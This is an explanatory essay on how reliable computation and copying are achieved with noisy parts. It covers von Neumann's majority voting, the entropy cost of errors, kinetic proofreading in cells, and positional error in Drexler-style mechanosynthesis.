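Computing with unreliable parts is harder than storing data in them, because the parts that correct errors also make errors. The mathematician John von Neumann first showed how to do it in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952). He believed "error should be treated by thermodynamical methods", and said his own treatment fell far short of that.

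Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, describe his method. Levels of the circuit that compute alternate with levels that correct errors. At a correcting level, a majority gate takes the outputs of three separate copies of the same computation and gives the answer that at least two of them share. If each copy is wrong with probability a, and the gate itself fails with probability ε, the result is wrong with probability

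a′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3a² − 2a³).

A working gate gives the wrong output only if at least two of the three copies are wrong, hence the a² term. With ε = 0.001, one vote reduces an error rate of 1% to 0.13%. Further votes reduce it to just above 0.1% but no lower, because the last gate can always fail.

Between votes, the computing gates increase the error rate. An error in any of a gate's three inputs can make its output wrong, so the output's error probability can be as high as 3a + ε. The next vote has to bring this back down to a. Putting 3a + ε into the formula shows that this is possible only if ε is below about 0.0073, which is von Neumann's threshold. The error rate can then be held at a through a computation of any length. This argument fails if ε is above the threshold, though a better design might still work.

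The exact threshold depends on the gates. When the copies are wrong almost half the time, a majority vote among three of them by perfect gates multiplies their small lead over chance by 1.5. If noise flips a gate's output with probability ε, it multiplies that lead by 1 − 2ε. The lead grows only if 1.5(1 − 2ε) is more than 1, so ε must be less than 1/6. Bruce Hajek and Timothy Weller proved in 1991 that 1/6 is the exact limit for formulas, which are circuits where each gate's output goes to only one other gate, if no gate has more than three inputs. Evans and Schulman extended the proof to any odd number of inputs, and with five the limit rises to 0.233. For more general circuits of three-input gates, they had shown that reliable computing is impossible above 0.21. "Reliable" here means only that the output is right more often than wrong by a fixed margin.

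*Tight Limits on Nonlocality from Nontrivial Communication Complexity* (2018) collects thresholds for other gates and kinds of noise, and *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) extends the method to signals with more than two values. All of these thresholds tolerate fairly high error rates. The Boltzmann factor is 0.0073 when the energy difference between right and wrong states is about 5 kT, so in principle that difference is enough to build a reliable computer. Riechers and colleagues estimate that present chips make about one error in 10²⁶ operations.

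### How many more gates

Voting on separate copies of every computation triples the hardware at each level, so a circuit 20 levels deep would need 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, copies of its first gates. Von Neumann avoided this with multiplexing, which carries each bit on a bundle of many wires and counts it as 1 if nearly all of them carry a 1. Each gate becomes a row of gates, one for each wire in the bundle. After each computing step, the circuit shuffles the wires at random and passes them in groups of three through majority gates. The shuffling makes errors with a common origin less likely to end up in the same vote.

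The chance that a bundle fails falls exponentially with the number of wires in it. A circuit of N gates needs each bundle to fail less than about once in N uses, so the number of wires per bundle only has to grow as the logarithm of N. Roland Dobrushin, Sergei Ortyukov and Nicholas Pippenger proved a general theorem that, if the noise is low enough, on the order of N log N noisy gates can compute whatever N perfect gates can.

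The constant can be large. For gates that fail once in 200 tries, von Neumann's scheme needs tens of thousands of times the hardware to bring the final error below one in 10¹⁸. *High-Threshold Low-Overhead Fault-Tolerant Classical Computation and the Replacement of Measurements* (2016) calls the scheme's random wiring a major impracticality, because each round of shuffling needs long wires, and says this led researchers to study grids of cells that interact only with their neighbours. Voting also makes circuits deeper and therefore slower (*Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, 2025).

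Engineers usually build circuits that vote less often. In triple modular redundancy, which Lyons analysed in 1962, three copies of a whole module, or even a whole computer, feed a single voting circuit. If each copy is wrong 1% of the time and the voting circuit is perfect, the result is wrong about 0.03% of the time.

For some functions, no design can avoid the logarithmic factor. One example is parity, which is whether the number of 1s among n inputs is odd. Computing it takes n − 1 perfect two-input gates, but on the order of n log n noisy ones. Changing any one input changes the answer, so the circuit must read every input reliably. If only a fixed number of gates read each input, there is a fixed chance that all of them fail together, and with enough inputs this is almost certain to happen for at least one. Peter Gács and Anna Gál extended the result to other functions that are equally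 sensitive to their inputs.

The factor is small when the gates are reliable. With a billion inputs and an error rate of 10⁻³, reading each input with four gates keeps the chance of missing any input below 1%. A designer can reduce errors further by raising the bit energy. Lowering the error rate from 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹⁵ takes about 28 kT more per bit, and the device loses very little of that energy if the controls change in the right order.

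### The entropy of errors

Von Neumann's construction gives the number of gates needed, and the second law sets a minimum on the energy they use. A gate that fails with probability p adds entropy to the computer, because nobody knows whether it failed on a given use. If failures are independent, each use adds k × h(p), where h(p) is the binary entropy in natural units. To keep working, the computer has to pass this entropy to its surroundings, which releases at least kT × h(p) of heat. For p = 10⁻³, the minimum is about 0.008 kT per gate operation, roughly a ninetieth of kT ln 2. At that rate, the minimum for a computer doing 10¹⁸ operations per second is only about 33 microwatts. For p = 10⁻¹⁵, the minimum falls to 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ kT per operation.

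This bound follows from physical law and applies to reversible computers too. Errors don't make reversible computing pointless, because the unavoidable heat shrinks almost in proportion to the error rate.

Real error correction releases far more heat because it has to find the errors. Suppose a machine keeps three copies of a bit, each wrong with probability 10⁻³. It compares the first copy with the second and the second with the third, and records whether each pair matches. The two results identify any single wrong copy. They almost always show a match, so their entropy is only 0.024 k, and an ideal reset would release 0.024 kT of heat. A standard reset erases them as if they were random bits and releases 2 kT ln 2, or 1.4 kT, 58 times as much. The machine could compress a long list of results before erasing it, but compression takes gates beyond those needed for the comparisons, and each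 switch of a small transistor gate loses about 6,000 kT.

Even in theory, a decoder can dissipate much more energy than the errors' entropy requires. *Thermodynamic characterization of message-passing* analyses a decoder for the Hamming code, which adds three check bits to every four bits of data. When some of the seven bits go missing in transmission, the decoder fills them in by passing messages between the bits and the rules that connect them. Decoding one block dissipates at least 0.514 attojoules at 300 K, or about 124 kT. The pattern of missing bits has an entropy of at most 7k ln 2, or 4.9k, which requires dissipating at most 4.9 kT.

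Most of the 124 kT comes from small routines that the program calls 30 times per block. The rest comes from the main program, mostly when it overwrites a register and merges different earlier states into one. The total excludes the energy for using memory, and it depends on an assumption about which states the hardware handles most efficiently. Under a different assumption, the main program's largest energy loss rises from 0.22 to 0.31 attojoules. Scaling up is also difficult because the main program has about 4.2 million reachable states even for seven bits, and the number grows exponentially with the length of the code.

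### Quantum error correction

Quantum computers are the most demanding case. They store information in qubits, which can be in combinations of 0 and 1, and in present machines qubits fail far more often than transistors. A quantum computer cannot copy an unknown state, so it can't take a vote among copies to correct errors. Instead, it spreads the state of one logical qubit, the unit the program uses, over many physical qubits and checks whether groups of them agree, without measuring the data itself.

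Theorists have also designed self-correcting quantum codes, which Tanabe counts as passive memories. Working machines correct errors actively.

A qubit can suffer a flip, a change of phase or both. If the three are equally likely and the total error rate is 10⁻³, the errors have an entropy of 0.009 k per qubit. The surface code, one of the best-studied schemes, makes about one check per data qubit in every round. A version with 625 data qubits has 624 checks, and resetting all their results as if they were random bits would release at least 430 kT of heat, compared with less than 6 kT for the entropy of the data qubits' errors. The checks also use noisy operations, which add more errors.

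Superconducting machines make a round of checks about once a microsecond, so this one logical qubit would produce over 600 million results per second. An ordinary processor has to work out which errors occurred as fast as these results arrive. If it switched just a hundred transistor gates, it would use 600,000 kT per result, nearly a million times the minimum for resetting one random bit. Refrigeration and control electronics use additional energy. A computer can replace the measurements with further quantum gates, but the errors' entropy then ends up in extra qubits, which the computer still has to reset.

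Almost all of this energy goes into finding the errors and running the equipment, so the amount depends on engineering. No known law requires a decoder to use anywhere near 600,000 kT per result.

### General bounds and bounds for one machine

Some recent papers look for a direct link between a machine's error rate and its dissipation. *Thermodynamics of Classifiers* (Hasegawa, 2026) derives such a link for machines that sort inputs into two classes, as a cell receptor does when it distinguishes harmful molecules from harmless ones. The machine jumps at random between a fixed number of states. It starts in the same state for both classes, but its jump rates depend on the input's class. After a time τ, an observer guesses the class from the machine's state.

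If both classes are equally likely, the probability of a wrong guess is at least

½[1 − √(1 − exp(−n))].

Here n is the number of jumps the machine would make in time τ at its initial rate for each class, added up over the two classes. For n = 1, at least 10% of guesses are wrong. For larger n, the minimum error rate is close to ¼exp(−n), so an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ requires n to be at least 33. Like Van Vu and Saito's limit for erasure, this is a minimum on activity, not heat.

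Another of Hasegawa's bounds does involve entropy production, and it implies that a machine that produces no entropy can do no better than chance. If entropy built up at a constant rate and reached a total of 1 k for the two classes together, at least 17% of classifications would be wrong. Once the total passed about 4.9 k, the bound would set no limit. It therefore rules out accurate classification with almost no dissipation, but it can't show that very accurate classification needs much dissipation.

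Hasegawa's bounds hold whatever the states are and however the rates differ between the classes, but they assume that the rates stay constant during the process. They therefore don't cover machines whose controls change over time, such as the slow four-step eraser, which reaches low error rates with almost no dissipation.

*The Thermodynamic Cost of Computing with Heat* derives stricter limits for a much narrower class of devices. Its artificial neurons represent bits as temperatures, and each outputs its answer by heating or cooling a small reservoir. The reservoir's temperature fluctuates for two reasons. The heat flow is irregular, and making it steadier requires more entropy production, according to the thermodynamic uncertainty relation. The temperature of a small reservoir also fluctuates at equilibrium, and no amount of dissipation can prevent that.

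In the paper's example, the reservoir has a heat capacity of 100 k, and the inverse temperatures (1/kT) that stand for 0 and 1 differ by a factor of two. If the neuron produces 50 k of entropy, at least 2.3% of its answers are wrong. With unlimited dissipation, the minimum error rate falls to 0.04%. The paper also finds that a network has a maximum depth because each layer adds its own errors. A network with an overall error rate of no more than 1% can have at most 23 layers.

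These limits depend heavily on the design. By the same formula, a reservoir four times as large would reduce the minimum error to about 10⁻¹¹ and allow more than 700 million layers. The depth limit also assumes no error correction between layers, which von Neumann's majority votes would provide.

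## Copying accurately in molecular machines

Living cells also have to get reliable results from noisy parts. When a cell copies its DNA or builds a protein, it must pick each building block from a mixture in which some wrong ones fit almost as well as the right one. *Kinetic Proofreading Can Enhance Specificity in a Nonenzymatic DNA Strand Displacement Network* gives error rates of only about one in 10,000 for building proteins and one in a billion for copying DNA. If these rates were close to a limit set by thermal noise, artificial machines of the same size would face that limit too.

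### Choosing by binding strength

Suppose a wrong molecule binds to the machine more weakly than the right one by an energy Δ. If both are equally common and binding reaches equilibrium, the Boltzmann factor gives the ratio of wrong to right molecules in the binding site:

error = exp(−Δ/kT)

A Δ of 4.6 kT gives an error of 1%. If wrong molecules outnumber right ones, the error rises in proportion.

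The ribosome reads genetic instructions three letters at a time, and molecules called tRNAs bring it the amino acids. In *Many Will Enter, Few Will Win*, Koslover, Lin and Phillips (2025) estimate that nearly matching tRNAs outnumber the right one four to one and bind about 4 kT more weakly. Selecting tRNAs by binding strength alone would then give an error rate of about 7%. For a protein of 300 amino acids to be free of errors at least half the time, the rate must be below about 0.2%.

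Sartori and Pigolotti (2015), in *Thermodynamics of Error Correction*, estimate the equilibrium error rate for DNA at about one in 100, while *Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics in Biochemical Systems and Its Application* gives one in 10,000 to one in 100,000. Both estimates are far above the observed rate.

A larger Δ would reduce the error without any fuel. Charles Bennett argued that copying close to equilibrium can in principle be as accurate as one likes. An error of one in a billion requires a Δ of 20.7 kT. But copying this way is slow, because binding reaches equilibrium only if right molecules also have time to come and go before the machine commits to one. The right molecule's binding energy must be at least Δ, since a wrong molecule's can't be less than zero. If the right molecule makes a trillion attempts to escape per second, a binding energy of 20.7 kT keeps it in place for about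 a millisecond. For an error of 10⁻¹⁵, the wait is about 17 minutes.

A machine can also select the right molecules by reaction speed. If wrong molecules have to cross an energy barrier that is higher by δ, they react at exp(−δ/kT) times the rate of right ones. The reaction must be driven strongly forwards, because close to equilibrium the barriers have little effect on the error. In one of Sartori and Pigolotti's examples, wrong molecules have an energy 3 kT higher and a barrier 10 kT higher. The equilibrium error is about 5%, but with enough driving it falls towards 0.005%.

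### Checking a second time

John Hopfield in 1974 and Jacques Ninio in 1975 independently proposed another method, kinetic proofreading, which uses the same small energy difference more than once. In Hopfield's scheme, with Δ = 4.6 kT, it works as follows:

1. The machine binds a molecule. Wrong molecules fall off 100 times as fast as right ones, so at equilibrium the site holds one wrong molecule for every 100 right ones.
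2. A fuel molecule, such as GTP, breaks apart and switches the machine and its bound molecule into an activated state. This happens at the same rate for right and wrong molecules.
3. In the activated state, the bound molecule has another chance to fall off, and wrong ones again do so 100 times as fast.
4. If the molecule is still there, the machine adds it to the chain.

Let f = exp(Δ/kT), which is 100 here, and let x be the rate at which activated right molecules fall off, divided by the rate at which the machine adds them to the chain. A fraction 1/(1 + x) of activated right molecules and 1/(1 + fx) of activated wrong ones end up in the chain, so

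error = (1/f) × (1 + x)/(1 + fx).

If nothing falls off in step 3, x is zero and the error is 1/f, or 1%. As x grows, the error approaches 1/f², or 0.01%. A second check of the same kind would lower the minimum error to one in a million.

The fuel makes step 2 effectively one-way. Without it, molecules could enter the activated state directly from the surroundings, and the ratio of wrong to right molecules would return to its equilibrium value however many states the machine had. Koslover and colleagues found that very weak or very strong driving from the fuel leaves only one check. Most molecules bypass the first check when driving is very weak, and when it is very strong, the machine activates them before they have had time to fall off.

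Proofreading wastes fuel whenever an activated molecule falls off. Yu, Kolomeisky and Igoshin (2021), in *The energy cost and optimal design of networks for biological discrimination*, derived the smallest number of wasted fuel molecules, C, for each molecule added to the chain at an error rate η:

C = (1 − η²f²)/[(1 + η)(ηf² − 1)]

The table gives the results for f = 100, assuming that each fuel molecule supplies 20 kT.

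| Error | Right molecules discarded after activation | Fuel molecules wasted per molecule added | Energy wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 9% | 0.11 | 2 kT |
| 0.02% | 49% | 1 | 20 kT |
| 0.011% | 91% | 10 | 200 kT |
| 0.0101% | 99% | 100 | 2,000 kT |

The first tenfold reduction in errors wastes little energy because the machine discards most wrong molecules and few right ones. Close to the floor of 0.01%, it has to discard nearly every molecule. The waste depends on how close the error rate is to the floor, which depends on Δ. If Δ were 6.9 kT instead of 4.6 kT, an error rate of 0.01% would waste only about 0.2 kT per molecule.

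### Ribosomes and polymerases

An *E. coli* ribosome adds roughly 10 to 20 amino acids per second. Koslover and colleagues put measured reaction rates into a simplified version of Hopfield's scheme and estimated that the ribosome wastes about 0.1 GTP molecules per amino acid, or about 30 for a protein of 300 amino acids. The waste is small because the first check, which uses no fuel, rejects enough wrong tRNAs that over 90% of those reaching the activated state carry the right amino acid. The second check is stricter, with an energy difference of about 8 kT. Together the two checks would allow about one error in 40,000, but the ribosome's actual error rate is about ten times higher.

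DNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA, has one site that adds letters and another, called an exonuclease, that can cut off the last letter added. *Thermodynamic cost, speed, fluctuations, and error reduction of biological copy machines* (2020) reports that in the polymerase of T7, a virus that infects bacteria, the exonuclease makes errors about 100 times rarer. In *E. coli*, other enzymes also search the new DNA for mismatched letters and replace them. Together, these mechanisms reduce the error rate to about one in ten billion, while the bacterium copies up to about 1,000 letters per second at each point of copying.

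Yu and colleagues compared the fuel that three molecular machines waste with the minimum possible at each machine's error rate. The T7 polymerase was almost at the minimum. An enzyme that attaches the amino acid isoleucine to its tRNA was also close, and the need for speed kept it from getting closer. The ribosome wasted considerably more than its minimum, possibly so that it could build proteins faster. *Thermodynamic cost, speed, fluctuations, and error reduction of biological copy machines* also concludes that the ribosome is mainly optimised for speed. The low figure from Koslover and colleagues, which comes from a simpler model, is compatible with the ribosome's excess waste, since a small amount of wasted fuel can still be several times the minimum.

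### What accuracy itself costs

The figures in the table apply to one design. Sartori and Pigolotti looked for a relation between error and dissipation that would hold for any machine that builds a copy along a template, the molecule it is copying. For machines that spend energy to bring the error below its equilibrium value, as most biological ones do, they found

error ≥ equilibrium error × exp(−S_w),

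where S_w is the entropy produced for each wrong building block that ends up in the copy, in units of k. By their estimates, DNA copying reduces the error from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁹, so S_w must be at least 16.

That amount is small and applies only to the wrong letters. With one wrong letter in a billion, it averages 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ k per letter copied. A second relation in the same paper covers all the letters and requires only about 0.01 kT more work per letter than copying at equilibrium. Sartori and Pigolotti found that proofreading soon produces far more entropy than their bound on the error requires.

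In their model, the copy stays attached to the template, and the stronger bonds between matching letters supply some of the free energy that accuracy requires. But a useful copy has to detach. Ouldridge and ten Wolde (2016), in *Fundamental costs in the production and destruction of persistent polymer copies*, showed that detachment changes the energy balance. Breaking the bonds requires putting back the energy they released when they formed. The detached chain's sequence is less random than it would be at equilibrium, which gives the chain a higher free energy.

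If the four DNA letters are equally stable, a perfect copy of a known template stores kT ln 4, or 1.39 kT, more free energy per letter than a random chain of the same length. A copy with 1% errors stores 1.32 kT more per letter than the random chain. Going from 1% errors to none therefore raises the minimum free energy needed by only 0.07 kT per letter. As with erasing a bit, this minimum levels off as the error approaches zero.

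This free energy is stored rather than dissipated, but the cell can't use it for anything else without undoing the copy. Ouldridge and ten Wolde point out that a more accurate replicator therefore ties up resources it could have used to produce more offspring.

Separation also removes any equilibrium preference for the right sequence, so the template has to act as a catalyst, making the right sequence form faster. Ouldridge and ten Wolde describe an idealised procedure in which outside controls change slowly and the copying is reversible. A machine that runs by itself under steady conditions cannot follow this procedure. They predict that if such a machine ran reversibly, its copies would be random, so it has to dissipate some energy to copy with any accuracy. They do not give a minimum dissipation for each error rate.

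These amounts are small compared with the energy needed to join the letters. *Information-to-energy trade-offs and the optimal alphabet of polymer replication* (Hernández, 2026) estimates that assembling DNA from loose letters takes 14 to 22 kT per letter. This includes 8.6 kT for the chemical bond and 9 to 14 kT for gathering letters from a dilute solution, less a few kT that the letters release by stacking on each other. In Hernández's model, an alphabet of four letters would transmit the most information per unit of energy if assembly took only 1.4 kT. Hernández suggests that DNA's much higher assembly energy is useful because it stops random chains from forming without a template.

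*Non-equilibrium correlations in minimal dynamical models of polymer copying* (2018) gives a limit on copying accuracy for very long chains that peel off the template as they grow. If joining the letters does not release enough free energy, the chain can grow only if its sequence is partly random, because the disorder makes up the shortfall. Fuel can make up the shortfall instead, and the limit allows perfect copies once the bonds and the fuel together release free energy at each step.

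### Short copies and maintained mixtures

The free energy needed for copying changes again once a finished copy mixes with other molecules. Poulton and Ouldridge (2021), in *Edge-effects dominate copying thermodynamics for finite-length molecular oligomers*, found that the overall free-energy change then depends on how common the copy's sequence already is in its surroundings, compared with how often joining random building blocks would produce it. If all sequences are equally common by both measures, an accurate copy takes no more free energy than a random one. Making a sequence that is already unusually common takes more.

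Accuracy still makes it harder for the chain to grow. With two kinds of building block, each correct addition to a chain on a template is less favourable by kT ln 2 than a random addition, so if growth raises the free energy, the barrier increases with the chain's length. In Poulton and Ouldridge's simulations, short chains often got over this barrier, but chains of 100 blocks hardly ever formed unless joining the blocks was favourable. In *The long and short of templated copying*, Poulton (2021) describes the limits accuracy imposes as hard thermodynamic bounds for infinitely long copies and as kinetic barriers for finite ones.

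Cells also break copies down and reuse the parts. Qureshi, Ouldridge and Poulton (2024), in *Information propagation in far-from-equilibrium molecular templating networks*, asked how pure a mixture can remain when molecules are continually being made and destroyed. They assumed M possible products, all equally stable, and several chemical pathways for making or destroying each one. Let ΔG be the largest difference in free-energy change between two of these pathways. In a steady state, the fraction of the mixture that consists of the desired product is at most

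1/[1 + (M − 1) exp(−ΔG/kT)].

For example, there are about 400 ways to pair an amino acid with a tRNA, counting all the tRNAs for the same amino acid as one. Keeping a mixture in which only one in 100,000 molecules is not the chosen pair requires a ΔG of about 17 kT, roughly the energy from one molecule of ATP, the cell's main fuel.

The bound doesn't require the cell to dissipate 17 kT for each molecule it makes and destroys. Suppose there are two products, right and wrong, and two catalysts. One catalyst favours making molecules, and the other uses fuel to favour destroying them. The mixture is purest when the right product forms and breaks down almost entirely through the first catalyst, and the wrong product almost entirely through the second. Each product is then in equilibrium with its own catalyst, at concentrations in the ratio exp(ΔG/kT) to 1. Almost no molecules are made by one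 catalyst and destroyed by the other, so the entropy production can be arbitrarily close to zero.

This is possible because a catalyst can speed up one product's reactions more than another's without producing entropy, since fluctuation theorems don't determine the relative rates of competing reactions. Qureshi and colleagues use this to revise Bennett's argument that making RNA on a template and then destroying it with an unselective enzyme must use at least kT ln 4 of free energy per letter. To maintain a single long sequence, the pathways do have to differ by about that much, but the system doesn't have to dissipate that energy.

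Cells do not work this way. They make and destroy RNA by different routes, and Ouldridge and ten Wolde calculate that an unselective route dissipates close to kT ln 4 per letter when the RNA consists of accurate copies of a limited number of templates. Qureshi and colleagues suspect that practical limits on the speed and selectivity of catalysts prevent cells from using the reversible method. Some networks can't reach the bound whatever their reaction rates. The bound applies only to steady states. Soon after a reaction starts, a selective catalyst can produce an almost pure product even if ΔG is zero.

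These results are consistent if we distinguish the free energy a copying system must have available from the free energy it must lose. An accurate copy of DNA stores up to 1.39 kT per letter, and a pure mixture of tRNAs needs pathways that differ by 17 kT, but neither amount has to become heat. How much heat the system releases depends on how it makes and recycles its copies.

### When speed, accuracy and energy compete

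Many papers treat kinetic proofreading as a compromise between speed, accuracy and energy. *Trade-offs and thermodynamics of energy-relay proofreading* mentions several "no-go theorems and trade-off relations" from earlier work, and Yu and colleagues call their limit a fundamental error–cost bound. In *Nonequilibrium Theory for Molecular Machine Design*, Yang and Dill (2026) argue that the three goals compete only when the machine reaches the limit of its kinetic capacity.

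Their main example is the T7 polymerase. Right letters bind to the enzyme and leave it again at certain rates, and Yang and Dill call the sum of these two rates the traffic, τ. Each right letter that stays bound ends up either in the new DNA, at a rate J, or cut off again by the exonuclease, at a rate J′. In a steady state, J + J′ is therefore the rate of binding minus the rate of leaving. A difference between two positive numbers can't exceed their sum, so

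J + J′ ≤ τ.

Copying and discarding share this capacity, so an enzyme at the limit can discard more only by copying more slowly. Below the limit, the reaction rates can change so that copying becomes faster and more accurate and also uses less energy, even though each fuel molecule supplies the same amount.

Yang and Dill calculated a series of such changes, starting from the natural enzyme. Whenever the calculation reached a traffic limit, they raised the limit tenfold and continued. Their path therefore shows that the second law permits improvement in all three respects, but not that a real protein could achieve it. Near the end of the path, proofreading would have to run backwards and produce fuel.

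Yang and Dill also tested what happens when a single energy barrier changes. In both the T7 polymerase and the ribosome, most of the changes that increased speed also increased energy use. The one change that improved everything was making it harder for the machine to discard right molecules without affecting how it discards wrong ones. Yang and Dill call this a "free lunch", and both natural machines had already gained nearly all they could from it.

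This change is also the main point of disagreement with Yu and colleagues, who let all the reaction rates vary but kept the ratio between the rates for right and wrong molecules fixed at every step. They assumed that altering an enzyme's structure raises or lowers the barriers for both kinds of molecule by the same amount, which makes the trade-off unavoidable. Whether it can be avoided therefore depends on chemistry, specifically on how selectively a change in structure can affect one of two similar molecules.

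The two papers otherwise agree more than their wording suggests. Yu and colleagues found that the ribosome operates some way above the bound they derived, and a machine in that position can in principle reduce both its errors and its fuel use. Both papers also find that changing how strongly the machine holds molecules in its various states affects its speed but not the ratio of wrong to right products. *Kinetic Proofreading and the Limits of Thermodynamic Uncertainty* (2019) also identifies conditions in which ribosomes and polymerases have a weaker trade-off between speed and error for a given energy use.

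Yang and Dill are right that no general law forces the three goals to compete in every case. The competition may still be hard to avoid in practice, because real enzymes have limited traffic and the two that Yang and Dill studied have little left to gain from the easiest improvement. Both sets of limits are device-class bounds, one for machines with a fixed traffic and the other for machines with a fixed ability to distinguish correct from incorrect molecules at each step.

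### Have cells reached a physical floor?

The error rates of cells do not show a physical limit on accuracy. The ribosome makes about ten times as many errors as the minimum possible with its two checks. Each additional mechanism made DNA copying more accurate, and thermodynamics does not rule out another. By the formula of Yu and colleagues, one more check with f = 100 could make the remaining errors ten times rarer using about 2 kT per letter, compared with the 14 to 22 kT needed to assemble the DNA. The extra check would take time, and there may have been little selection pressure for it.

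Wolpert and colleagues' earlier estimate that the ribosome is within a factor of ten of a thermodynamic bound concerns its energy use, not its error rate. The T7 polymerase is close to a limit on both error and fuel, but that limit comes from the small differences between the four bases and how many times the enzyme checks them.

The designer of an artificial machine might be able to choose building blocks that are easier to tell apart. With a Δ of 10 kT, binding alone would give about one error in 22,000, and one round of proofreading could reduce this to about two in a billion. These error rates are only for picking the right molecule, and a machine that builds precise structures also has to put it in the right place.

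## Placing atoms precisely

The machines in a cell rely on the right molecule drifting into place. In mechanosynthesis, a machine instead uses a tool to hold a reactive molecule, carry it to a chosen spot and press it there until it bonds. Most forecasts of precise nanoscale machines depend on this process. Errors can occur because thermal motion shakes the tool towards the wrong spot, or because the tool causes the wrong reaction even when it is correctly positioned.

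### Drexler's proposal

The engineer K. Eric Drexler set out the idea in his book *Nanosystems* (1992), which proposed factories made of diamond and similarly stiff materials, working in a vacuum. Tiny arms would build parts by adding molecular fragments one after another, and larger devices would join small parts into bigger ones, up to objects large enough to handle. According to GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, Drexler claimed that such systems could position molecules to about 0.1 nanometres, perform more than a million operations per second with each device, and assemble a one-kilogram object in less than 10,000 seconds (just under three hours).

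A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so a single arm placing a million atoms a second would need 1.6 trillion years to build it. Finishing in an hour would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ arms. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) says the assembler arm in Drexler's book contains 4 million atoms. If the arms were pure carbon, all of them together would weigh only about a gram. Their weight is therefore no obstacle, but they would have to work very fast and make very few mistakes.

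### How far heat moves the tool

An arm that holds a tool in place behaves like a spring. Pushing the tip sideways by a distance x takes an energy of ½k_s x², where k_s is the stiffness in newtons per metre. Thermal motion gives this energy an average of ½kT, as for any spring, so the variance of the tip's position is

σ² = kT/k_s

With a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre at 300 K, the typical displacement σ is 0.02 nanometres, about an eighth of the length of a carbon–carbon bond. Moving the tip by a whole bond length, 0.154 nanometres, takes 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, or 29 kT. If the arm is equally stiff in both sideways directions, the chance that the tip is at least a bond length off target at any moment equals the Boltzmann factor for that energy, about 4 × 10⁻¹³.

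A smaller displacement may be enough to cause an error. If the nearest wrong site is one bond length away, the tip is closer to that site than to the right one once it strays more than half a bond length toward it. Moving the tip half a bond length takes a quarter of the energy of moving it a full one, about 7 kT, and the chance of being that far off is 8 × 10⁻⁴.

| Stiffness | Temperature | Typical displacement σ | Chance of being a bond length off | Chance of being half a bond length off |
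|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 N/m | 300 K | 0.026 nm | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 70 |
| 10 N/m | 300 K | 0.020 nm | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | 8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10 N/m | 77 K | 0.010 nm | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁹ | 8 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 65 N/m | 300 K | 0.008 nm | 2 × 10⁻⁸¹ | 6 × 10⁻²¹ |

These probabilities are for a single moment. A tip that hovers for a microsecond while vibrating a trillion times a second has about a million chances to stray, so the error rate per operation could be a million times higher. To offset that, the energy difference must be about 14 kT larger.

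The lowest and highest stiffnesses in the table are Drexler's estimates for two versions of a tool that pulls hydrogen atoms off a surface. The less stiff version is long and thin, and the stiffer one has a braced base. An arm and its tool act like two springs in series, so their variances add. An arm with a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre holding the thin tool is equivalent to a single spring of 5.7 newtons per metre. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, therefore advise designers to check the stiffness of everything that connects the tool tip to the workpiece.

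The arm is easier to stiffen than the tool, because an arm's stiffness grows in proportion to its size if its shape stays the same. Drexler's arm is about 100 nanometres tall and 30 wide. A solid diamond rod with those dimensions, fixed at one end, has a stiffness of about 120 newtons per metre, though joints and gears would make a working arm softer. A protein rod of the same size would be several hundred times softer, and its tip would move by about 0.1 nanometres. Drexler would accept less precision in the first machines he would build, which would use biological materials. According to GiveWell, he expects them to position things to about a nanometre, which is too coarse for placing small molecules.

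Cooling an arm to a quarter of its absolute temperature halves its thermal displacement. But some motion remains even at absolute zero, because a particle cannot be perfectly still in quantum mechanics. For a pair of carbon atoms held with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, the remaining spread in position is about 0.009 nanometres.

The formula for the variance follows from physical law for any spring in equilibrium. It does not set a minimum error rate, because a designer can choose the stiffness. Like the barrier that protects a bit, stiffness uses no energy by itself.

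### The energy price of each atom

Each reaction an arm carries out also has to go forwards and not reverse. For a reaction to be 10¹⁵ times as likely as its reverse, it has to release about 35 kT, or 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, according to the fluctuation theorems. For a kilogram of carbon placed one atom at a time, this comes to 7.2 million joules, or 2 kilowatt-hours.

The bonds in the product involve much more energy. Each atom in diamond shares four bonds with its neighbours, which works out to two bonds per atom. At half an attojoule per bond, the bonds in a kilogram add up to about 14 kilowatt-hours. The feedstock has bonds too, so a factory need not supply or lose all of that energy. But the energy needed for reliability is a small fraction of the energy already involved in the chemistry. It also rises slowly as the error rate falls, only doubling between 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻³⁰.

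The 35 kT bound applies only to machines that run under steady conditions. A machine that changed its controls in the right order could in principle recover much of the energy, as the slow eraser does.

Drexler's own estimate is lower than 2 kilowatt-hours. According to Rintamaki, Drexler calculated that a one-kilogram factory could build a one-kilogram product in about an hour while giving off 1.1 kilowatts of heat. For a carbon product, that is 19 kT per atom, including all friction. The arms would have to place several atoms at a time or recover some of the energy from each reaction to stay within 19 kT per atom at an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵. Rintamaki is sceptical of the estimate because it assumes Drexler thought of most of the ways such machinery loses energy to friction.

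### Errors in large parts

If each placement goes wrong with probability p, independently of the others, a part made of N atoms is perfect with probability

(1 − p)^N ≈ exp(−Np).

The table shows how large a part can be if half of all attempts are to be perfect.

| Errors per placement | Number of atoms | Side of a diamond cube with that many atoms |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 | 0.5 nm |
| 10⁻⁶ | 690,000 | 16 nm |
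| 10⁻⁹ | 690 million | 160 nm |
| 10⁻¹² | 690 billion | 1.6 micrometres |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 690 trillion | 16 micrometres |

Even with an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵, a kilogram of carbon would have about 50 billion atoms out of place. A large product therefore has to work despite some flaws.

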